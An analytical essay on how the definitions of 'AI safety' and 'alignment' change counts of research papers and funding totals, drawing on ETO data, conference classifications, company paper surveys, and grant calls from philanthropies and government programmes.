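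Most of the prominent topics in ETO's count of AI safety papers concern systems already in use. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* highlights clusters of papers on data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. On ETO's *AI safety* page, the German engineering company Robert Bosch ranks eighth among companies, with 93 articles from 2019 to 2024.

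Toner and Acharya, also at CSET, describe AI safety differently, as research to identify, prevent and mitigate "unintended behavior in AI systems". A course that teaches radiologists when to trust their software could count under ETO's definition but would fit this one poorly. ETO would count a robustness paper regardless of its author's motive, but inclusion in the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* depends on why a paper was written. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did.) One of the database's maintainers called some papers by Dan Hendrycks borderline, despite their quality, because they would probably have appeared even if nobody were working on the safety of transformative AI.

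### How ETO finds the articles

CSET staff used the definition to label a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those with a precision of at least 74% on part of the sample. It used these rules to provisionally label a larger set of articles, trained a machine learning model on those labels, and ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus. The corpus covers more than 280 million scholarly articles in all fields, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

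The figure of 74% describes the individual rules, not the finished classifier. A classifier's errors also affect a list of papers differently from a total. If it flags $F$ articles with precision $p$ and recall $r$, the true number of relevant articles is

$$T = F \times \frac{p}{r}$$

Suppose the finished classifier also had a precision of 74%. Of the 45,000 articles it flagged, 33,300 would be about safety. If its recall were also 74%, it would miss as many safety articles as it wrongly included, so the total of 45,000 would be correct even though about a quarter of the flagged articles were not about safety. With a recall of 60% the true total would be 55,500, and with a recall of 90% it would be 37,000.

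The 2% also depends on what counts as AI. CSET trained a classifier to identify AI papers, using the subject tags authors choose for their preprints. Its precision was 83% and its recall 85%, so it wrongly includes about as many papers as it misses, and on similar papers it would overstate the amount of AI research by only about 2%. The boundary of AI safety is probably a larger source of uncertainty, since ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac, the tool that publishes these figures, warns that emerging topics have "fuzzy boundaries" and that readers should treat the numbers as estimates.

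ETO applies the same classifiers to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and publishes the labels, as ETO's *Documentation* for that dataset explains. Anyone who filters OpenAlex with the "AI safety" label also gets papers on bias and explainability, so other researchers can adopt ETO's definition without reading it.

### How the press used the 2%

The news site Semafor had exclusive early access to ETO's first results, which covered 2017 to 2022 and also put safety's share of AI papers at 2%. It reported that there seemed to be more talk about safety than data, and that the low share raised questions about the priorities of governments and companies. It also reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, but only 1% of China's. Further down, the article explained that ETO had used a broad definition that went beyond existential risk.

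The article gave two opposite readings of the same data. Its writer argued that politicians who want strict AI rules should also want far more public research funding. The writer also observed, on behalf of people who want AI to develop faster, that 30,000 safety papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology.

ETO's definition of AI safety is broad and includes research on bias and explainability. If safety by this definition is only 2% of AI research, research on avoiding AI takeover is very probably a smaller share. The count of 30,000 safety papers should not reassure anyone worried about takeover, because most of those papers may be about something else. Neither number measures effort directly, because companies don't publish all their research.

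### The 2026 conference count

The researchers behind the conference count took all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026, apart from those for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning work on frontier (the most advanced) AI and misalignment
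- truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety. ETO would also count much of the work on reliability, explainability and fairness.

| Year | Classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
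| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold, but the conferences also grew, so the share of papers about safety rose 25-fold. Both figures start from only nine safety papers in 2019. If the model missed another nine that year, the share rose only about 12-fold. It may well have missed some, because a definition built around frontier AI fits the abstracts of 2026 better than those of 2019, when few researchers wrote about the risks of language models.

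The researchers also checked whether the safety papers had links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text they could retrieve. These figures are lower bounds, and the researchers estimate that they missed about 10% of the affiliations. Even so, most of the growth came from people outside specialist safety organisations. Counting papers by motive, as the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* does, might therefore show much slower growth.

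### How much depends on "alignment training"

The model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics, and 457 papers fell under "alignment training". A post-training paper is among the 457 only if the model had first classified it, from the title and abstract, as AI safety rather than general capabilities. The published rubric includes a seven-point scale for how central safety is to each paper, which can be used to look for borderline cases.

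Removing all 457 papers gives a simple test of how much the total depends on them. The total falls to 1,871, or 3.4% of accepted papers. Other choices about topics matter more:

| Topics counted as safety | Papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| All except alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| All except interpretability | 1,671 | 3.0% |
| All except both | 1,214 | 2.2% |
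| Scalable oversight, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, model organisms | 239 | 0.4% |
| The same without scalable oversight | 75 | 0.1% |

The last two rows are meant to cover only the topics closest to takeover avoidance. Agent foundations is the theory of how goal-directed systems reason, control means keeping a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. The selection is too strict because it leaves out some papers on interpretability or monitoring that are about hidden goals. But the corpus, years and denominator are the same in every row, so the thirtyfold range comes entirely from the choice of topics.

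Removing the 457 papers doesn't show how the count would change if the model drew the line between safety and capabilities elsewhere. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a rough count of RLHF preprints rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, as RLHF "stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice". If, for example, the three conferences accepted 500 post-training papers in 2025 that the model classed as general capabilities, counting all post-training as alignment would raise that year's safety share from 6.1% to 10.2%. The total is probably more sensitive to the post-training papers the model left out than to those it included.

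Some of these decisions may depend on the word "alignment" itself. Suppose two teams invent the same way of training a chatbot on people's preferences, and one writes that it "improves alignment with human values" while the other writes that it "raises user ratings". A language model might easily class the first paper as safety and the second as capabilities. To test this, researchers could replace "alignment" with a plain description of the training in each of the 457 abstracts, and add the word to a sample of post-training papers in the capabilities class. They could then run the classifier again and count how many papers change class.

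### The jump from 2023 to 2024

From 2023 to 2024, safety papers rose from 101 to 370, and their share rose from 1.5% to 4.2%. Alignment training made up about a fifth of safety papers over all eight years. If it also made up a fifth in each of these two years, it grew from about 20 papers to about 73, accounting for about 53 of the 269 additional papers. Without alignment training papers, the share would still have risen from 1.2% to 3.3%.

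Alignment training could explain the whole rise in share only if at least 234 of the 370 safety papers in 2024 were about it. That is 63%, more than three times its average share over the whole period. The other seven years would then have at most 223 alignment training papers between them, although 2025 and 2026 alone produced 1,743 safety papers. This is possible but unlikely, so most of the rise probably came from other topics.

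The timing of the conferences may explain more. Submissions for ICLR 2023 closed in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2024 conferences were the first to give researchers at least several months to respond to ChatGPT before every deadline.

### Definition, corpus and years

The main counts differ in several ways at once. The table also includes Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers and an estimate from ETO's newer data.

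| Count | Definition | Corpus | Years | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Broad, includes bias and explainability | English-language AI articles | 2018–2023 | Classifier trained on rules | About 45,000 (2%) |
| ETO, newer data | The same | The same, with revised data | 2019–2024 | The same | About 56,000 (roughly 3%) |
| Roytburg and Miller | AI safety or AI ethics | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 6,442 (6.3%) |
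| 2026 conference count | Frontier AI and misalignment | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Language model | 2,328 (4.2%) |

The estimate in the second row, 2.8%, is about 56,000 safety articles divided by about 2 million AI articles. ETO's newer data show 11,829 safety articles with American authors, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI and medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles.

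From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's 2.8% for the same years. The conference count's overall figure of 4.2% is higher than ETO's only because it includes 2025 and 2026, when the safety share was much higher and the conferences were at their largest.

The remaining gap between 1.9% and 2.8% combines the effects of definition, corpus and method. The choice of corpus can have a large effect, since the same definition gave shares of 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors. ETO also found that the average safety article had 28 citations, while the average AI article had 16. If prominent research contains more safety work, ETO's definition might give a share above 2.8% at these three conferences. The effect of the definition would then be larger than the raw gap suggests.

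Revisions to the data can also change a count. ETO's earlier figures imply about 13,500 safety articles with American authors from 2018 to 2023, but its newer data include only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so moving the window forward a year should have raised the number. ETO improved its records of authors' affiliations between the two counts, which probably explains much of the fall.

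The cleanest way to measure the definition's effect is to change only the definition. The conference data are public, so a researcher could add the papers on reliability, explainability and fairness to the safety papers and compare the new share with the one ETO's definition would give for the same conferences.

### Language models as judges of relevance

The conference researchers say that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is inherently fuzzy. They revised their instructions to the model until the results seemed fair by their own criteria, but in their summary they report no check against human readers like the one Roytburg and Miller made. They also considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, which would be the most useful score for counting work on AI takeover, but found language models poor at this and people sometimes contradictory.

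In 2019 the model classed only 9 of 2,701 papers as safety, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false positive rate that year was about 0.33%. The same rate across all 55,794 papers would produce about 186 false positives, or 8% of the safety total. The rate may have risen since, because many more papers now mention harm or alignment in passing. If it averaged 1%, there would be about 540 false positives, nearly a quarter of the safety total. Either way, a constant error rate can't explain why the share of papers classed as safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%.

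Other projects that use language models to sort safety papers also warn about errors. *The Guardrail*, a website that tracks new safety research, reports both false positives and false negatives, and its developer is still revising the model's instructions. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used two versions of Claude, switching to the cheaper one once the number of papers became clear. It also includes Claude's scores for the papers' novelty and applicability, but advises readers not to rely heavily on them.

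There is better evidence on how well models judge the quality of safety research. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models could look at two research proposals and pick the one that experienced safety researchers would prefer. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals answering 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in safety. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

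The researchers' first preferences agreed with those of their colleagues 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that the researchers still held with strong confidence after discussion. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each with a clear difference in score, and estimated human accuracy on it is 77%. The best model in the August 2026 study, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and nearly all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points.

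A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had a fair chance, because the people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. These limits may explain some of the low scores, but a model that classifies tens of thousands of abstracts works under similar ones.

The 60% figure does not estimate how often the conference classifier was right, because deciding whether a paper is about safety is much easier than deciding whether its idea is good. But the classifier could still make one of the same mistakes as the models. Each proposal answered a question, and the instructions told both people and models not to focus on how well it did so. The models often did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared one rose by 17 percentage points. A classifier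 given a definition of safety might similarly favour abstracts that repeat the definition's words.

Pairs of researchers could check this by labeling a few hundred abstracts on the border between alignment training and capability work, discussing the ones they disagree about, and comparing their final labels with the model's.

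## How totals of AI safety funding depend on the definition

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety. A tally from the effective altruism community, last updated in January 2025, puts its AI safety giving at about $336 million. A 2026 database of events in the field's history gives about $304.5 million as the sum of the funder's yearly totals, but only $176.8 million as the sum of its individual grants. All three figures cover the same funder, which publishes its grants, so most of the difference comes from how people counted.

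### How a tally is built

Anyone who makes such a tally chooses which funders to include and which of their grants. They then decide how much of each grant counts as safety, and remove money that appears twice. If $a_i$ is the size of grant $i$, $w_i$ the share of it that fits the definition, and $d_i$ the share that another entry already covers, the total is

$$T = \sum_i a_i \, w_i \, (1 - d_i)$$

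Suppose a foundation gives $4 million for tests that look for hidden goals in AI models, $3 million for fairer lending software and $2 million for making a chatbot more helpful. It gives another $1 million to a smaller fund, which passes the money to a second team that tests for hidden goals. The five grants add up to $11 million, but the foundation spent only $10 million because the last $1 million was granted twice. Someone who counts all of it as AI safety will report $10 million, and someone who counts only work on preventing AI takeover will report $5 million. If the chatbot team calls its work "alignment" and the second person takes this to mean protection against takeover, they will report $7 million instead, and that extra $2 million is the only difference between these totals that comes from the word itself.

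Real tallies also depend on choices that are unrelated to the meaning of "alignment" and affect the total more. The community tally includes cryptocurrency gifts worth $15 million to MIRI and $25 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks. Its chart leaves out another cryptocurrency gift to the same institute, worth $665 million in 2021, which is about twice the tally's total for Open Philanthropy.

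Pledges also complicate the totals because they may not be paid in full. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, pledged about $160 million when it opened in 2022, but the exchange went bankrupt that November. The fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety according to the community tally, while the grants named in the database total only $18.7 million.

Annual totals can also mislead when they count grants by award date. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. A tally by award date puts the full $11 million in 2021, though the grant gave the center about $2.2 million a year to spend.

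How a grant is labelled can affect the total even when its amount is certain. In the database, Open Philanthropy's technical safety giving in 2017 totals $43.2 million, including a single $30 million grant to OpenAI for general support. General support can pay for anything the recipient does, so the safety label records what the funder hoped to achieve.

The database also lists only $1.04 million in grants for interpretability. By its count, the subject's share of research attention was 37 times what one would expect from its funding. But the community tally lists a $2.6 million grant from Open Philanthropy to the research group EleutherAI for "Interpretability Research", which the database must have left out or filed under another heading. Adding it would cut the ratio from 37 to about 11.

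*AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) describes how hard it is to decide what share of an organisation to count as AI safety. It consists of notes by a contractor who spent several weeks estimating the staff and spending of every AI safety organisation for MATS, a research training programme. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for example, also supports work on risks unrelated to AI. It helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, so the same dollar can appear in the accounts of the funder, the administrator and the group. Non-Trivial, which runs a fellowship for young researchers, devotes an estimated 10–25% of its money and effort to AI risk, so counting the whole organisation would overstate its contribution by a factor of four to ten.

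### The 500 public grants

The best-documented count of public money is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. It covers US National Science Foundation (NSF) grants in the fiscal years 2018 to 2022 from the computer science directorate, the main source of the agency's AI grants. The researchers searched for terms such as "machine learning" and "computer vision", which returned about 1,000 grants a year, and drew a random 100 from each year. They deliberately kept the search broad to miss as few AI grants as possible, and discarded unrelated grants when they read the titles and abstracts.

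They then assigned each AI grant a main research direction, and a second or third if it seemed to have several aims. Four directions counted as "trustworthy AI": interpretability, robustness and safety, fairness, and privacy. The other directions were improving AI's capabilities and applying existing AI to another subject. "Alignment" was neither a category nor a search term. A grant for instruction tuning could have gone under capabilities or under robustness and safety, depending on how the applicants described its purpose.

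If grants are classified by their main direction, about 10–15% of the AI money went to trustworthy AI each year. About 6% went to robustness and safety, and about 2% each to interpretability and fairness. Trustworthy AI's share rises to roughly 18% over the whole period if it also includes the full value of every grant with a partial focus on it. Counting those additional grants at half their value gives about 15%, assuming a main share of 12.5%.

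NSF programmes devoted specifically to trustworthy AI received about $20 million a year, or 2.5% of the nearly $800 million the agency spent on AI research. Applying the broader shares to the same $800 million gives $80–120 million for research mainly aimed at trustworthy AI (10–15%), and $144 million if research partly aimed at it is included (18%). But these shares come only from the computer science directorate, while the $800 million covers the whole agency. If that directorate supplied half the money and the rest of the agency funded no trustworthy AI, the total for research mainly aimed at it would be $40–60 million.

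The yearly figures are also uncertain because they come from small samples. The federation doesn't say how many of each year's 100 grants were about AI. If 60 were, and all were the same size, a 2% share for interpretability would be about one grant. A measured share of 12% for trustworthy AI would be about seven grants, and the true share could plausibly be between 4% and 20%. Pooling all five years would narrow this to about 8–16%. The federation found no trend in the overall share, but it could easily have missed one with so few grants.

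The choice of categories may also be hiding a decline. Privacy research rose from under 1% of the money in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, while the total for trustworthy AI stayed at roughly 10–15%. Someone who leaves privacy out of trustworthy AI could therefore use the same 500 grants to report a decline from about 10–15% to 4–9%. Someone counting only research relevant to AI takeover would also exclude fairness, and much of what is left concerns systems that fail on unfamiliar data.

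### Later public grants

The NSF has since announced $10.9 million for 11 projects under Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a programme it ran with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. The projects include a monitor for self-driving cars and home robots, methods for keeping power systems safe in rare events, and a way of testing driving software in unusual but realistic situations.

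Only one of the 11 summaries mentions aligning AI with human values, in a list that also includes preventing bias and building public trust. A project at Harvard seeks mathematical assurance that generative AI will not stray from its intended behaviour, in both the near and the long term. Its goal is probably at least as close to AI safety researchers' concerns, but its summary does not contain the word "align". A search for that word would therefore have found only one project and undercounted the programme under almost any definition of safety.

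The programme's call for proposals also tried to separate safety from capabilities. It excluded projects that would make systems safer mainly by raising their scores on ordinary measures such as accuracy. For example, it would exclude a plan to make a medical classifier safer simply by making it right more often. The rule would still allow some projects that improve capabilities, since a better way to see how a model works might also help people build stronger models.

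Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million planned for the programme. The community tally counts the NSF's planned $10 million for 2023 as academic funding. Adding that $10 million to Open Philanthropy's total may count some of the same money twice.

Later work does not update the federation's percentages. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) sorts announcements of federal grants that directly fund AI by type of project, and counts 60 for creating or using AI tools and 124 for AI as a research area. It counts announcements rather than dollars and does not separate safety research from other work. One example is a grant to help public-safety workers use AI to identify objects at emergency scenes, which shows that a keyword search for "safety" can mislead as easily as one for "alignment".

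Budget documents are also hard to search. The NSF's 2026 budget request, in *Artificial Intelligence*, lists explainability and robustness among many kinds of foundational AI research. That sentence begins "In alignment with these priorities", using "alignment" in its ordinary sense rather than to mean AI alignment.

### Philanthropy, companies and universities

The community tally uses a much narrower definition than the federation does. It counts research on reducing risks from advanced AI, including existential risks, and leaves out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. By this definition, Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million.

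Open Philanthropy provides close to half of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, which the fund distributes in smaller grants. To avoid counting this money twice, the tally subtracts it from Open Philanthropy's row and counts it only when the fund spends it.

Because companies have no grants to add up, the tally multiplies the estimated size of each safety team by its median salary, then doubles the result to cover computing, offices and other costs. For Anthropic, it assumes a team of 10 to 40 people who cost about $600,000 each. The total for Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Conjecture, a smaller company, is about $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million.

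Doubling wages to estimate total spending is a rough compromise. MIRI spent 1.6 times its wages in total, and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent 3.3 times. Using MIRI's ratio would lower the estimate to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to about $53 million. Team size matters just as much, and it depends on which employees count as safety staff. Counting another 100 people at $600,000 each would add $60 million and nearly triple the total.

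University funding is even harder to count. The tally's lower bound is $220,000 a year, which covers only academics connected with effective altruism. Its upper bound is $64 million, about 290 times as much, because it also covers other academics whose work might help indirectly, which is the kind of research Leech wanted to count. The tally's best guess is about $1 million, partly because effective altruist funders already pay for most of the academic safety groups it lists. Including the NSF programme raises this to $11 million for 2023.

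Open Philanthropy, SFF and the four companies account for about $108 million in 2023. Adding the lower-bound estimate for universities barely changes this total, but adding the upper-bound estimate raises it to $172 million. A reader could report either total as "spending on AI safety" without misstating any grant.

### From $46 million to $400 million

A 2026 guide for people seeking grants puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety donations in 2025 at about $400 million, spread over 226 grants. Five other funders gave about $141 million between them:

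| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

According to the guide, some money may appear in more than one row because these organisations also fund one another or pass on each other's grants.

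The largest funder's giving appears to have risen almost ninefold in two years, from $46 million in 2023 to $400 million. Some of this growth is certainly real. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024. The number of researchers grew more slowly. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) fitted a curve to the history of technical AI safety organisations and found that their number grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%. If the largest funder's giving had grown as fast as staff, it would have risen by 46% in two years, from $46 million to $67 million.

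The rest of the difference could be real, since funders can pay for more computing, larger salaries, policy work or several years of support at once without immediately increasing the number of technical staff. But the two figures also come from different people using different methods. The guide counts public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, while the earlier figure comes from an analysis of Open Philanthropy's grant database.

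Applying the guide's method to the grants of 2023 would separate growth from changes in counting. If that produced $100 million, for example, the ninefold rise would split into two parts:

$$\frac{400}{46} \;=\; \frac{400}{100} \times \frac{100}{46} \;\approx\; 4 \times 2.2$$

Giving would have grown fourfold, and the change of method would account for the remaining factor of 2.2.

A change in what is counted can look like growth in funding. Counted by cause area, SFF's giving to AI hardly changed between 2023 and 2025, although the totals listed for its AI safety giving rose from about $30 million in the community tally for 2023 to $35 million in the guide for 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* looked at the websites of all 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding, assigned each to one or two cause areas, and found that 86% of a total of about $34 million, or about $29 million,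 went to AI. The guide also lists 89 grants, so its $35 million appears to cover the whole round, including work on biosecurity.

The expected figures for 2026 will be harder to compare with those for earlier years. They include $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation groups these grants under "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Macroscopic Ventures funds work on the welfare of AI systems, the misuse of AI and cooperation between AI systems. A donor who worries only about AI takeover would count only some of this money.

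### What the grant calls admit

Grant calls are useful because funders have to tell applicants what qualifies. OpenAI's December 2023 call, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, offered $10 million for research on AI systems more capable than people. It uses "align" in two senses within a few sentences. It describes RLHF as the way "we align AI systems to ensure they are safe" today, then warns that RLHF may fail once people can no longer judge what a system has done.

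OpenAI counted RLHF as alignment in its call for proposals, but the money was for a harder problem. It asked for work on using weaker supervisors to train stronger models, understanding what happens inside models, and using AI to help people check the work of other AI. It also welcomed research on honesty, resistance to attack and better tests. A team that only wanted to make ChatGPT more agreeable would have struggled to fit this description.

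OpenAI made the grants in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. A comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* says that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, one of his philanthropic organisations. A tally that lists $10 million for OpenAI and at least $5 million for Schmidt would report at least $15 million for a $10 million programme.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has a narrower stated purpose than its name suggests. *Our priority research areas* asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Both are close to takeover avoidance. But the institute also invites proposals outside its listed topics, and *How to apply* encourages anyone who is unsure whether a project fits to apply anyway.

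In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute told applicants that it would consider work on image models, data privacy, computer security and policy if they could show a link to AI safety. Post-training work qualifies on similar terms. In *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, the institute asks for techniques that give a model "specific safety properties", such as reward models that are harder to exploit. An ordinary project to raise user ratings would not meet that standard, though a company could later use a better reward model for that purpose.

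The institute chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications. According to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the programme's funding was £27 million, an average of £450,000 a project. A team of economists will study how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems. A team at Stanford will test a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. The team hopes to make training results more predictable and easier to steer towards safe behaviour, but will also test whether a related change to the model speeds up training and improves performance. Someone counting only takeover research might include this project in full, in part or not at all.

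Much of the £27 million could also appear in other totals. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, so adding the programme's £27 million to OpenAI's entry in a list of corporate donations would count that money twice and give £32.6 million. Canada's AI Safety Institute promised up to $1 million through CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, for work by Canadian researchers. Companies may receive investment instead of a grant, in return for shares, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Anyone totalling the funding has to decide whether to count an investment that might make a profit, or credits at their list price, as donations.

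*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each of the programme's 16 backers to judge proposals by its own criteria, so what counts as "alignment research" may differ between backers even within this one fund.

The institute also uses the word differently in another programme. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists four priorities for grants of up to £200,000, one of which is alignment with human intentions. Control is a separate priority in that fund but falls within the scope of the Alignment Project. A search for money given to "alignment" would therefore include a control project funded by the Alignment Project but miss the same project if the Challenge Fund supported it.

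Some funding calls do not have "alignment" in their titles. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) uses a term that the federation applied to fairness and privacy as well as safety, and it accepts research questions beyond those it lists. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a request for proposals in technical AI safety, lists "alignment stress tests" as one of several research areas, along with ways to bypass a model's safeguards and tests of control methods.

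| Call | Main term | What it admits |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Safe | Guarantees and tests for robots, vehicles, power systems and generative AI |
| OpenAI, Superalignment grants | Alignment and safety of superhuman AI | Oversight, interpretability, honesty, resistance to attack, tests |
| UK AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | Alignment and control | Misaligned AI, plus privacy, security or policy work linked to AI safety |
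| UKAuthority on the Challenge Fund | Security | Misuse, control, alignment and resilience as separate areas |
| Schmidt Sciences | Trustworthy AI | Technical work on trustworthiness, including questions not listed |
| Open Philanthropy | Technical AI safety | Jailbreaks, control evaluations, alignment stress tests and other areas |

### Whether the word itself inflated a total

None of these tallies is a documented case of the word "alignment" inflating a total. The federation did not use the word to find or sort grants. The community tally and the 2026 guide start from funders whose purposes their writers already know, then look at their grants. Replacing "alignment" with a clearer term in every grant title would probably change these totals very little. The large differences come from whether the totals include fairness, universities, company staff or a single very large gift.

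The word "alignment" could distort the estimate for companies more than any other. If a company calls its whole post-training department an alignment team, an estimate of its safety staff based on job titles may include people who work on making a product more useful. There is no sign that this happened in the community tally, which used much smaller teams. But the tally cites OpenAI's invention of RLHF as an example of a company's contribution to AI safety, and a later estimate that applied the same reasoning to staff could be far higher.

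The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the word does no harm, because these tallies were not designed to detect such harm. An audit could test for it by giving two groups of grantmakers the same several hundred grant summaries, with the word "alignment" in one group's copies and a plain description of the work in the other's. Each group would judge how much of the money was for takeover avoidance, and the difference between their totals would be the amount the word added or removed.

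## What AI companies count and report as alignment

The companies that study how AI might go wrong use much of the same training to make their products pleasant to use, so a count of their "alignment" work can easily mix safety research with product work. Outside researchers have made three such counts. The companies' announcements and test reports show more directly what each company means by "alignment".

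### Eighty papers from three companies

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on "safe AI development" that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They use the term to mean developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They consider this broader than alignment, which they define as making a system act as its developer intends. To find the papers, they read the companies' websites and used a program to search preprint titles for safety terms. They included a paper if it appeared on a company's site or if its first author worked there, and they put each one in the single category that suited it best.

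The largest category, "enhancing human feedback", had 31 papers. It covers RLHF and methods that replace human raters with AI ones, but also research on how people could supervise AI whose work they don't fully understand. In one experiment of this kind, a weak model supervised a far stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman AI. The last column of the table leaves out all 31 papers.

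| Category | Papers | Share of all 80 | Share of the other 49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | 39% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | 20% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | 18% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | 6% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | 4% |
| Unlearning dangerous abilities | 2 | 3% | 4% |
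| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Leaving out the whole category would exclude too much, because some of the 31 papers are about the harder problem of oversight. If 10 of them were, leaving out only the other 21 would leave 59 papers, 17% of them on oversight. Delaney and colleagues published their list, so anyone could read the 31 papers and separate out those on oversight. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour methods that are ready to use, such as RLHF, because these bring benefits sooner and more reliably.

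By any of these counts, few papers were directly about takeover. Power-seeking, honesty and model organisms account for seven papers, which is 9% of the 80 or 14% of the 49. Some work on interpretability and evaluations could also help detect hidden goals, so seven is probably too low. Delaney and colleagues do not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study model organisms. They also see a commercial reason to neglect power-seeking. An AI that manages a supply chain has to make complex plans and pursue its objectives persistently, and some methods of reducing power-seeking might limit its ability to do so.

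The first version of the study had only 61 papers because faulty code had excluded some. Correcting the code added 19 papers, more than half as many as the 31 that depend on the most disputable question of definition, whether to include the feedback category.

### A wider count of companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and covered January 2020 to March 2025. Among 9,439 papers on generative AI, it found 1,178 on safety and reliability, of which 383 came from companies and 795 from universities.

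The study's "all generative AI" row appears to exclude the safety papers, since the figures reach 9,439 only when the two rows are added. If so, safety and reliability papers made up 15% of company papers and 12% of university papers. If each institution is credited only for its share of a paper's authors, the company figure rises to 17% (255 of 1,527) and the university figure stays at 12%.

Strauss and colleagues define alignment in two ways. In a footnote, they equate it with post-training. But they gave a wider definition to the language model that sorted the papers, telling it to include work on making systems "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as work on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. A paper on making a chatbot more useful and a paper on whether a chatbot deceives its overseers would therefore both count as alignment.

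In Strauss and colleagues' charts of company papers, alignment ranks second to testing and evaluation in both number of papers and citations. This supports their view that companies concentrate on work done before a product's release. But the ranking doesn't measure how much companies do about AI takeover, because it would be the same whether nearly all the alignment papers were about helpfulness or nearly all were about deception.

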